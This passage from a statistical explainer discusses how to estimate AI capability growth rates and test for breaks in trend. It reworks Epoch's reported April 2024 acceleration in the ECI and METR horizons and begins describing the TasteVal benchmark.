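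These intervals estimate how much the rate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. METR pointed this out when its revised suite lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new figure was within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that is weak reassurance because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. With so much overlap, the two estimates should differ by less than the interval suggests.

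Epoch calculates an interval for the ECI's growth rate by refitting the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the scores and taking the 5th to 95th percentiles of the slopes. When it forecasts the next model's score, Epoch also adds the scatter of models around the line, using Student's t distribution. The interval for the growth rate leaves out this scatter, so it mainly covers errors in measuring the models, not the chance that developers happened to release unusually good ones late in the window.

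Resampling the models addresses that chance, but it works badly with only six. A third of the draws leave out Claude Fable 5, and about one in 50 contains only two different models. Keeping the six dates and resampling the residuals instead would give an interval of roughly 14.7 to 20.0, which excludes 14.2. But that interval is too narrow, because the procedure treats six fitted residuals as if they showed the full range of possible errors. The Student-t interval, 12.8 to 21.9, corrects for the small sample.

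| Interval | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled tasks | Which tasks are in the suite, and luck in the attempts | Scatter of models around the trend, wrong task lengths |
| Resampled models | Which models came out, and their scatter | Shared errors; too narrow with few models |
| Student-t | Independent scatter, with a small-sample correction | Shared errors, runs of similar models |

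All three assume a straight line. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, and allowed each AI model to be better or worse than the trend for its date. A straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted METR's newer data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Even an interval that covered every error in the scores would therefore understate the uncertainty in an extrapolation.

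METR's January table gives no interval for the most widely quoted rate, the 88.6-day doubling time since 2024. The interval for models since 2023, 107 to 161 days, can't be used in its place because a shorter window makes the estimate less precise. Cutting a three-year window to two years at the same release rate makes the standard error 1.8 times as large, by the formula for evenly spaced models.

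### Why doubling times have lopsided intervals

The doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, so a symmetric interval for the slope becomes a lopsided one for the doubling time. Under Naam's rule of five ECI points per doubling, a slope of 17.4 points a year would double the 80% horizon every 105 days. The slope's limits of 12.8 and 21.9 correspond to 143 and 83 days, which are 38 days above that estimate and 22 days below it. If the slope's interval included zero, the doubling time would have no upper limit.

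It's therefore safer to calculate the interval for the slope and then convert its two ends to doubling times than to attach a plus-or-minus figure to a doubling time. METR's interval for the rate since 2023 has the expected longer upper side, extending 24 days below the central figure and 30 above. The interval around 207 days has a longer lower side, with 41 days below and 33 above, because the bootstrapped slopes were themselves skewed.

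### When older data help

Even if the growth rate really did change recently, discarding all the data from before the change can make the estimate of the new rate less accurate. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed this for forecasts. Older data bias the estimate towards the old rate, but they also make it less noisy. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a little bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces the variance. The paper aimed to minimise forecast errors, but the same trade-off applies to estimating a slope.

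This example uses a series with one record a month and a residual spread of one point. The growth rate rises at the release of the sixth-latest model, so a fit to the last six models is unbiased. The table shows how adding older models affects the estimate. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. All figures are in points a year.

| Older models added | Bias, if the rate rose from 14 to 17 | Standard error | Typical error, rise from 14 to 17 | Typical error, rise from 7 to 17 |
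|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 12 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

For the smaller change, adding three older models cuts the typical error by more than a third, and even a window that starts a full year before the break gives a smaller error than the unbiased fit. For the larger change, adding one older model lowers the typical error slightly, from 2.9 to 2.5, but adding three or more raises it above 2.9. Adding three older models helps if the rate changed by less than about seven points a year.

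Pesaran and Timmermann proved more generally that data from before a break are more useful when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the data have become noisier since. All three conditions could apply to the ECI. Any recent change is probably small and only months old, and Epoch's 90% intervals widen from 3.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

The best window depends on the date and size of the break, which the analyst doesn't know. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that estimated both and then calculated the ideal window usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because its estimates were too inaccurate. Averaging the forecasts from many windows required no break date and did well when the break was small. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, kept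 all the data but gave different weights to the periods between breaks, which reduced the prediction error in their simulations.

Those simulated series had 100 to 200 observations, far more than any list of record-setting AI models. The more elaborate methods are therefore hard to use here, but two simpler lessons still apply. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two to three times as many observations as unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six models, and the last six records are just enough. Averaging the slopes from different windows is also easy. The 13 ECI slopes for start dates from March 2023 to November 2025 have a mean of 15.5 points a year, a more cautious estimate of the current rate than 17.4.

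An average like this is useful to someone who needs a single number for the current rate, but it's a poor way to find out whether the rate has changed, because the older data make any change look smaller.

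## Testing whether the growth rate changed

A test for a change in the growth rate compares a straight line with a line whose slope changes at some date. The second line always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so the question is whether it improves the fit by more than chance usually would. The *null hypothesis* is that the growth rate did not change. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an improvement at least as large as the one in the data. The right test depends mostly on whether the analyst chose the date before looking at the scores.

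### A date named beforehand

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gave the standard test for a known date. This invented series of twelve record-setting models, one per quarter, shows how it works:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 104 | 105 | 109 | 111 | 115 | 118 | 123 | 125 | 131 | 133 | 138 |

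Suppose that a new training method came into use between quarters 6 and 7, and that the analyst named this date before seeing any scores. The Chow test fits one line to all twelve models and then a separate line to each half. With S₁ for the sum of squared residuals around the single line and S₂ for the total around the two lines,

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k))

Here n is the number of models and k the number of parameters in each line, which is two. The single line rises by 13.7 points a year and has S₁ = 15.65. The separate lines rise by 11.4 and 15.5 points a year, and their squared residuals add up to S₂ = 2.48 + 3.77 = 6.25. F is (9.40 / 2) / (6.25 / 8) = 6.02. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. For straight lines, the exact p-value is S₂ / S₁ raised to the power (n − 4) / 2, which is 0.399⁴ = 0.025.

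The null hypothesis is that both the intercept and the slope stayed the same, so a jump in level can produce a large F even if the slope didn't change. The p-value assumes independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread in both periods. When the spread may differ, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) recommends a Wald test that estimates the spread separately for each period. Each period needs at least three models, because a line always fits two scores perfectly.

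When the new period has too few models to fit a separate line, Chow's forecast test checks whether the new models fit the old line. The analyst replaces S₂ with the sum of squared residuals from a line fitted to the earlier models alone and, in the numerator, divides by the number of new models instead of k. A line through the first nine quarters has S = 6.21 with seven degrees of freedom (nine models minus two parameters). For the last three models, F is (9.44 / 3) / (6.21 / 7) = 3.55, which is below the 5% threshold of 4.35, so three models are too few to establish the change with this test.

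A significant test result at a chosen date doesn't show that the trend changed on that date. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations with a slope change halfway through. The Chow statistic was 374 at the true date, but it was also highly significant at two wrong dates, with values of 11 a quarter of the way through and 18 three quarters of the way through. An analyst who tested only one of the wrong dates could easily attribute the change to whatever happened then.

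### A date picked from the data

Analysts often have no date in mind and try them all. Allowing at least three models on each side leaves seven possible dates in the invented series:

| Break after quarter | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₂ | 7.71 | 5.78 | 5.86 | 6.25 | 6.31 | 8.85 | 7.71 |
| F | 4.12 | 6.83 | 6.67 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 3.07 | 4.12 |
| Ordinary p-value | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.059 |

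The best fit puts the break after quarter 4, with an ordinary p-value of 0.019. That p-value is valid only for a date chosen in advance, and this one was the best of seven. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 30% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but it is still above 5%. Picking the date by looking for a bend in the plot and then running a single Chow test causes the same problem.

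Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts calculate the test statistic at every candidate break date and use the largest. The usual distribution theory doesn't apply to this maximum, because the break date has no true value under the null hypothesis of no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the large-sample distribution for a wide class of models, and its corrigendum (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate thresholds. When testing for a change in two parameters, the 5% threshold for twice the F statistic is 5.97 at a single date in the middle of the sample. It rises to 11.72 for a search over the central 70% of the sample, the usual range, and to 12.80 for the central 90%.

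The invented series has a largest k·F of 2 × 6.83 = 13.7, which exceeds the threshold of 11.72. But these thresholds assume a large sample and, as Hansen notes, explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. Release dates always increase, so a trend line violates the second assumption. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the tests to trends and derived their large-sample behaviour. Scientists routinely use trend tests of this kind. For example, *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) compared a single line with the best one-break model, excluding break dates in the first and last 10% of the sample.

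Small samples are a separate problem. When nothing has changed, k·F exceeds 11.72 at any given date 0.3% of the time with unlimited data but 2.7% of the time with twelve AI models, because the estimate of the noise is itself uncertain. Large-sample theory can be inaccurate even for long series. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US output on about 200 quarters of data and got a p-value of 0.008 from large-sample theory but 0.106 from a simulation based on the data.

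Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always getting the threshold from a bootstrap, even when a table exists. For a trend line the procedure is:

1. Fit a single line to the real scores and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random and add it back to the line, at the same release date. This produces a series with similar noise and no break.
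3. Search all the candidate dates in the new series and record the largest F.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

If the errors are independent and normal, the analyst can draw normal noise instead of flipping residuals. Apart from simulation error, the p-value is then correct for any number of models, because the largest F doesn't depend on the slope of the line or the size of the noise.

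The *Bonferroni correction* is a rougher check that needs no simulation. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives an upper limit on the p-value for the whole search. For the invented series, the limit is 7 × 0.019 = 0.13. The true value is between 0.019 and 0.13, so the search with two separate lines doesn't settle whether the growth rate changed, although the test at the named date appeared to.

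The date of the break is also uncertain, since F is nearly the same for breaks after quarters 4, 5, 6 and 7. Hansen found a similarly flat curve for US output, which he judged consistent with a weak break or none. The 90% interval for the date was 1979 to 1982 by one method and 1981 to 2011 by another.

### Two lines that meet

Separate lines can differ in level as well as slope. If only the growth rate could have changed, a continuous two-segment fit saves a parameter:

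y = a + b·t + d·max(t − ψ, 0)

The last term is zero until the break date ψ and then grows with time, so the slope is b before the break and b + d after it. The null hypothesis is d = 0. If the break date was chosen in advance, this is an ordinary t test on d with n − 3 degrees of freedom. With ψ halfway between quarters 6 and 7, the slope of the invented series rises from 11.6 to 15.8 points a year, with a t statistic of 3.61 and a p-value of 0.006. The Chow test gave a p-value of 0.025 at the same date because it also estimated a jump in level, which was very small. The extra power of the t test depends on the assumption that the two lines meet at the break. If the level did jump, the fit would treat part of that jump as a change in slope.

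When the date of a break is unknown, it can be estimated with an iterative method that Vito Muggeo published in 2003 and that the R package *segmented* implements. *Classification of abrupt changes along viewing profiles of scientific articles* (2020) used it to find sudden changes in how often people viewed papers. For a single break in a trend, each round amounts to fitting separate lines on either side of the current date and moving the date to where they cross. Starting at 6.5 quarters, the lines cross at 6.07, and the next round gives the same answer. Starting at 5.5, they cross at 5.31, with a better fit (5.86 against 6.25) and slopes of 10.8 and 15.3 points a year. The method can therefore stop at a date that fits better than nearby dates but not best overall, so it's worth trying several starting dates.

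Testing this bend raises the search problem again. Davies's approximation from 1987, also available in *segmented*, starts from the test statistic for d at each candidate date. If M is its largest absolute value and V adds up all its rises and falls from one date to the next,

p ≈ Φ(−M) + V · e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −M. Analysts double the result when the slope could have changed in either direction. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III. A Statistical Study of Non-Linearity* (2016) applied the test to pulsating stars, to see whether the relation between brightness and period bends at ten days.

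The approximation is unreliable for a series as short as a list of AI records. In the invented series, for dates from quarter 3 to quarter 10, M is 3.87 and V is 3.7, and the formula gives a p-value of about 0.001. An ordinary t test at the best date, with no correction for the search, gives 0.004. The corrected p-value should not be lower than the uncorrected one, but it is here because the formula treats t statistics with nine degrees of freedom as if they were normal.

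*Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) recommends the pseudo-score statistic, an alternative that Muggeo proposed in 2016. It avoids searching for the date by replacing the bend at one unknown date with the average of the bends at all candidate dates. The average's shape doesn't depend on the scores, so an ordinary t test on its coefficient remains valid. For the invented series, averaging over quarters 3 to 10 gives t = 3.63 and a p-value of 0.006, about the same as for the named date. The averaged bend resembles a bend in the middle of the sample, so the test loses more power when the change comes near either end.

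### Shuffling the residuals

Cancer researchers also want to know whether a rate has started to rise or fall faster, and they may have only a few dozen annual figures. In *JOINPOINT*, Chen, Feuer and colleagues describe the model as straight segments, usually on a log scale, that meet at dates estimated from the data, called *joinpoints*. A time-horizon series has the same form. In 2000, Kim, Fay and Feuer introduced permutation tests for joinpoints in cancer rates.

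The US National Cancer Institute's *Permutation Test Details* describes the procedure. The test statistic is the simpler model's sum of squared residuals divided by that of the model with more joinpoints. For the invented series, it is 15.65 / 5.86 = 2.67. The analyst shuffles the residuals from the single line, adds them back to the line in their new order, refits both models and recalculates the ratio. The p-value is the share of shuffled series with a ratio of at least 2.67. Each shuffled series gets its own best joinpoint, so the p-value already accounts for the search for a joinpoint. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007, so borderline results need more shuffles.

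National Cancer Institute notes on an annual report say that researchers have studied the permutation method in smaller samples, and urge caution about an older test by Lerman for which that work is incomplete. Still, Kim and colleagues proved the permutation method's significance level only for large samples. Shuffling also assumes that each error could equally well have occurred at any date. This is doubtful for the ECI, whose newest scores have the widest intervals, although Kim and colleagues extended their tests to errors of unequal size.

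The smallest ordinary p-value for a bend at any of the eight whole quarters from 3 to 10 is 0.004, so by the Bonferroni correction the p-value for the whole search is at most 0.03. When the lines are forced to meet, the invented series therefore shows a significant change even if the analyst didn't know the date in advance.

### More than one break

Progress could speed up and then slow down again, so a trend may have more than one break. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard procedure for detecting several breaks. As Boldea and Hall describe it, analysts first test the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of a fixed number of breaks, or of any number up to a maximum, usually five. If they reject that hypothesis, they test for an additional break within the existing segments, and they repeat this until they can no longer reject the hypothesis of no additional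 break. Each test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each one when the maximum is five.

The procedure usually requires each segment to contain at least 15% of the data. With 15 AI models, each segment needs at least three, which leaves only one degree of freedom after fitting a line. If the minimum is five models, a single break could fall in six places, but two breaks could fall only after the fifth and tenth models. Fitting two breaks would also mean estimating eight unknowns (three intercepts, three slopes and two dates) from 15 scores.

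Adding a second break also makes the slopes much less precise. Suppose 15 quarterly models scatter by 0.88 points, as the invented series does around its two lines. With one break near the middle, at a date chosen in advance, the slopes would need to differ by 1.9 points a year for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With two such breaks, neighbouring slopes would need to differ by 3.6 points a year, and searching for the dates would raise both figures. This is why 15 to 20 data points rarely support more than one break.

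Two breaks may have occurred even if they are hard to find. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, point out that tests for a single break can fail to detect one when the series returns to its original behaviour, as it would after a temporary lull. Searching for breaks one at a time is also risky in a trend. In many regressions, the first search finds one of the true dates if there are enough data, but Casini and Perron report a 2017 result by Yang that this fails for breaks in a linear trend, so it's safer to estimate both dates together.

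### Choosing a model with AIC or BIC

Instead of testing, analysts can score each model on its fit and add a penalty for its parameters. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria do this with different penalties:

AIC = n · ln(S / n) + 2p
BIC = n · ln(S / n) + p · ln n

S is the sum of squared residuals, p the number of parameters, and the lower value wins. A break in a Chow-type model adds an intercept and a slope, but the date also costs something, because the analyst picked it to make S small. Boldea and Hall describe work by Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj from 2011 in which a break date costs three times as much as an ordinary coefficient. For the invented series, with separate lines before and after the best date, this choice decides the result. The table gives the change in each criterion when the break replaces the single line:

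| Parameters charged for the date | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| BIC | −7.0 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

The model with a break has the better BIC if the break date counts as zero parameters or one, but the single line does if the date counts as three. The theory behind counting it as three again assumes a large sample and breaks of moderate size. But counting it as zero is clearly wrong when the date was found by a search, and a published BIC is hard to interpret unless the analyst states how many parameters the date counted as.

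The false positive rate of a BIC comparison depends on the number of AI models in the data, so a lower BIC does not correspond to a fixed significance level. If the trend has not changed, the break date was chosen in advance and the errors are independent and normal, BIC prefers two separate lines to one with probability n^(−(n − 4)/n), where n is the number of AI models. That is 19% with 12 models, 9% with 20 and 1% with 100. AIC has a false positive rate of 26% with 12 models, and searching for the date raises the rate for both criteria. If BIC counts the date as three extra parameters, it wrongly prefers a break at any one date 1.6% of the time with 12 models, and so at most 11% of the time over seven dates. An analyst who wants a 5% false positive rate can simulate series without a break to find how large the BIC difference has to be.

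### Runs of good models

All the p-values for the invented series assume that deviations from the trend are independent, but related models may deviate in the same direction. This *serial correlation* can produce false breaks, because a few strong models in a row at the end of the series look like a steeper slope.

Correlated errors make false positives more common in a test for a change in slope. One example is a test for a bend at a specified date in the middle of a series of twelve evenly spaced models, where neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance. The standard deviation of the estimated change in slope is 1.29 times what it would be with independent errors, and the noise estimated from the residuals is about a fifth too low. The typical t statistic is therefore about 1.6 times too large, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive roughly 20% of the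 time. Dividing by 1.6 would reduce the t statistic for the invented series from 3.61 to 2.2 and raise its p-value from 0.006 to about 0.05. Shuffling the residuals doesn't fix the problem, because it removes the correlation between neighbouring errors and so makes large changes in slope too rare in the simulated series.

In the extreme case, deviations never fade. Each model starts from the last one's score, so a lucky release raises all later scores. This is a *random walk* with upward drift, or a series with a *unit root*. The analyst should then compare the steps between scores instead of fitting lines to the scores. In the invented series, the five steps up to quarter 6 average 3.0 points and the six later ones average 3.8. The difference of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.96 and a p-value of 0.41. The same twelve scores therefore provide strong evidence of a change if deviations are independent,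 but almost none if they never fade.

The residuals from the two separate lines alternate in sign, so the noise in the invented series looks much more like independent errors than a random walk. Real series are often less clear, and econometricians have developed tests for a break in trend that work with either kind of noise. Casini and Perron describe a method by Harvey and colleagues that takes a weighted average of the t statistics from the scores and the steps. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* builds on a method by Perron and Yabu to get nearly the same false positive rate whether the noise fades or accumulates.

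Another approach is to estimate the correlation and widen the standard errors. *An Asymptotically F-Distributed Chow Test in the Presence of Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation* (2019) does this for a known break date, but the test would have to be redesigned for a trend line. Boldea and Hall warn that when the date is unknown, such corrections become very imprecise in short segments near the ends of the sample. With 15 to 20 models, it may be more informative to simulate series that have no break, using several plausible correlations, and report how the p-value changes with the correlation.

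### The dispute over US output

Economists had this argument decades ago over whether US output is a random walk. If it is, a recession lowers the path of output permanently; otherwise, output eventually returns to its trend. In the early 1980s, most of the evidence seemed to favour the random walk.

In 1989 Pierre Perron showed that the usual tests can fail to distinguish a broken trend from a random walk. He allowed for a sudden drop in the trend at the Great Crash of 1929, or slower growth after the 1973 oil shock, and took both dates from history. With these breaks in the model, he rejected the random walk for most of the series he examined. Output seemed to follow a stable trend that large events disturbed only once or twice in a century.

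Lawrence Christiano objected in 1992 that the dates weren't independent of the data. Economists had already seen the output series when they decided that 1973 was important, so ordinary p-values overstated the evidence for a break. He recalculated the p-values to allow for that search and concluded that postwar output gave no good reason to abandon a trend without a break. In the same year, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews reanalysed Perron's series with a test that estimated the break date instead of fixing it. The evidence against a random walk became weaker for many series but held up for several, including real output and industrial production.

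The dispute is relevant to AI because analysts can also take break dates from history, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. That is better than picking the best-fitting date, but AI has so many notable events that almost any bend in the data will be close to one. If the analyst would have accepted any of five events as the cause, the test should be treated as a search over five dates. The Chow p-value of 0.025 in the invented series could then be as high as about 0.13 after correction.

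### Which test to use

| Situation | Test | Source of the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Date named before seeing the scores; level and slope may change | Chow | F table; at least three models on each side |
| Date named; only the slope may change | t test on the bend in a continuous two-segment fit | t table |
| A few new models, too few for their own line | Chow's forecast test | F table |
| Unknown date; level and slope may change | Largest F (Quandt–Andrews) | Simulation at the real release dates |
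| Unknown date; only the slope may change | Joinpoint permutation test, or Muggeo's pseudo-score | Shuffled residuals, or t table |
| Similar deviations in neighbouring models | Tests by Harvey and colleagues or Perron and Yabu | Their own thresholds for long series; simulation at several correlations for short ones |
| Several possible breaks | Bai–Perron | Bootstrap; needs far more than 20 points |
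| Choice between models, with no fixed false positive rate | BIC, with the searched date charged as three parameters | None, unless the analyst simulates it |

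## Two reported accelerations checked step by step

Two published analyses report a speed-up in enough detail for a reader to rework the numbers. Epoch AI found a break in the ECI in April 2024. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a break in December 2025 in how efficiently AI models use computing power when they plan experiments. In both cases, the analysts searched for the break date.

### Epoch's break in April 2024

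The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public version of the index leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have enough benchmark scores. To look further back, Epoch included older models with as few as three scores, although every frontier model had at least four. Seventeen models set a record, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch then tried 5,000 candidate break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. For each one, it fitted two lines that meet at that date. It chose the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which was 8 April 2024, the day before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

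| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The intervals allow for uncertainty about the date because each bootstrap round resamples the models, picks out the new record-setters and searches for the date again. That uncertainty is large, with an interval for the date that spans 17 months and ends 24 days before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

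Epoch later published a correction. It had originally fitted the two lines and then shifted the second up or down until they met, which made the second line fit worse than necessary. Fitting both segments together changed the slopes by only about 0.1 points a year and moved the break by one day, from 9 April to 8 April.

Epoch used AIC and BIC to compare the two-segment fit with a single line, counting the break date as one parameter. The last column is a new calculation that counts the date as three parameters, which Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj's work supports when the date is found by searching the data.

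| | Single line | Two segments, date counted as one | Two segments, date counted as three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 47.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 52.7 |

Counting the break date as three parameters instead of one adds 2 · ln 17, or 5.7, to the two-segment model's BIC, so the single line then has the lower BIC. Epoch converted its BIC values into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. With the larger penalty, the factor is about 3 in favour of no break. The two-segment model still has the lower AIC, but by 1.2 points instead of 5.2.

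Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The two-segment model had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages are not the probability that the trend changed. An average resample contains only 11 different AI models, and both formulas count the six repeats as new evidence.

### What the AIC values imply

The published AIC values are enough to recover a test statistic. The rest of the arithmetic on Epoch's data is new too. Removing the penalties of 4 and 8 leaves 44.8 for the single line and 35.6 for the two segments. The difference is the likelihood-ratio statistic:

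n · ln(S₁ / S₂) = 9.2

With n = 17, S₁ / S₂ is e^(9.2/17), or 1.72. The break therefore removes 42% of the squared residuals. For one extra slope, the F statistic is

F = (S₁ / S₂ − 1) · (n − 3) = 0.72 × 14 ≈ 10

If Epoch had chosen 8 April 2024 before looking at the scores, this would be an ordinary t test with t = √10 = 3.2, 14 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.007.

Because Epoch searched for the date, this figure needs a correction, but a Bonferroni factor of 5,000 would be absurd for fits that are almost identical. A small-sample relative of Davies's approximation gives a usable upper limit if the errors are independent and normal:

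p ≤ p₁ + (L / π) · (S₂ / S₁)^((n − 4) / 2)

Here p₁ is the p-value for a single date, and L measures how much the shape of the bend changes as the date moves across the search range. After the straight-line part of each bend is subtracted, L is the sum of the angles between bends at neighbouring release dates, where each angle is the arccosine of the correlation between the two bends. For these 17 models L is 3.7, and the limit is 0.007 + 1.17 × 0.030 = 0.042. The search therefore raises the p-value from 0.007 to at most about 0.04, which is still evidence of a change but not overwhelming.

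An analyst might instead have named 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A bend at that date has an F of 6.9 and a p-value of 0.02. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on which the ECI builds, had already noted that the trend might have changed and that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Those observations came from much of the same data, so this date wouldn't have been independent of the scores either.

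Correlated deviations would weaken the evidence further. In the earlier example with twelve models, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring deviations made the t statistic about 1.6 times too large. As a rough guide, dividing t by the same factor here lowers it from 3.2 to 2.0 and raises the p-value to 0.07, even for a date named in advance.

### Three old models

Only six of the 17 records came before the break, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. In those 97 days the record rose from 104.0 to 118.6, or 55 points a year. Much of this rise is probably due to where the table starts. Gopher set the first record only because it is the oldest model in the data, just as LLaMA-65B would in a table that starts in 2023. Epoch AI urged caution about scores from before 2023, and the 90% interval for one of these models, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127.

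These refits use Epoch's scores and keep its break date:

| First model | Models before the break | Slope before | Slope after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 3 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 36 |

Dropping the three oldest models makes the evidence for a change much stronger. Those models lie far from any line that also fits GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so they account for most of the scatter around the two segments. Without them, the model with a break has a BIC 16 points better than the model without one, even when the break date counts as three parameters. Epoch reported that leaving out the data from before 2023 didn't substantially change its conclusions, which is consistent with the refits on whether there was a break.

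The size of the change, however, depends on the start date. The slope ratio is 1.9 with all 17 models, 3.6 from GPT-3.5 onwards and 6 from GPT-4 onwards. The last two are above the upper end of Epoch's interval. Nearly all of this variation comes from the earlier slope, because the later one stays close to 16. "Almost twice as fast" therefore describes only the result with all 17 models. Starting with GPT-3.5 is a reasonable alternative, and Epoch AI did so in its April report, but nobody who has seen the scores can claim to have chosen either start date independently of them.

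One record near the break also has a doubtful date. In the December data, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3 and has a release date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's September table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the December data probably paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Removing this point from the 17-model series makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record-setter in June, raises F from 10 to 12, and moves the best break date to about mid-May. The finding doesn't depend on the error, but a single misdated model can shift the break by a month.

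### How the fit did afterwards

Models released since December 2025 allow a better check, because they couldn't have influenced the choice of break date. For 9 June 2026, the two-segment fit predicts a record of 162.9 and the single line predicts 156.9. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The newer scores come from a later edition of the index, but both editions fix the scale with the same two models, so scores from the two editions should be comparable.

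The single line was already about three points too low by November 2025, which accounts for half of its forecast error. But growth continued at the later rate for another seven months. Together with the refits, this is good evidence that one constant rate doesn't describe the ECI frontier since 2022. It is weaker evidence of a sharp bend, because a curve that steepens gradually could have produced a similar forecast. Epoch stated that it had not compared the two segments with smooth exponential growth, a comparison it later made in its April report.

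### The same test on METR's horizons

Epoch AI also ran the analysis on METR's time horizons and found that growth was 40% faster from October 2024. The accompanying data contain 15 record-setting models. A new fit to those records, using two lines that meet in early October 2024, gives slopes of 1.27 and then 1.81 natural-log units a year, or doubling times of about 200 and then 140 days. F is again about 10, so the evidence is about as strong as in the full ECI series.

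The earlier slope again depends on a few old models. Only six records precede the break, and two of them are from 2019 and 2020. The next record, GPT-4, came almost three years later. GPT-2's horizon appears as 0.04 minutes, or about two seconds, with an interval that starts at zero.

The date of the acceleration is at least as uncertain in the horizon data as in the ECI. A piecewise fit discussed in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, more than half a year before the date from Epoch's fit. According to the same discussion, several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The two horizon fits differ from each other by more than either differs from the ECI estimate. It is useful that both measures show progress speeding up at some point in 2024, but they aren't independent evidence, because GPT-4,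 o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records in both.

### What TasteVal measures

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research, tests a model's experimental judgement, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from the results, apart from how well it writes code. To separate the two, the test splits the work between two AI agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results.

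The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the tasks, with the same Coder and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

Two measures come out of the same runs. The *performance multiplier* compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. The *compute multiplier* compares the computing time needed for the same score:

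compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model did worse, its multiplier is the time the expert took to pass the model's final score, divided by the model's 40 hours. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert baseline matched its final result with 7% of the compute.

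This comparison works only for models near the expert's level. A very weak model may never reach the score of the expert's first submission, and the formula doesn't measure how far a very strong model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use the model's release date to choose one of three references for comparison: GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5. They convert the results to expert units using models that can be measured against two neighbouring references.

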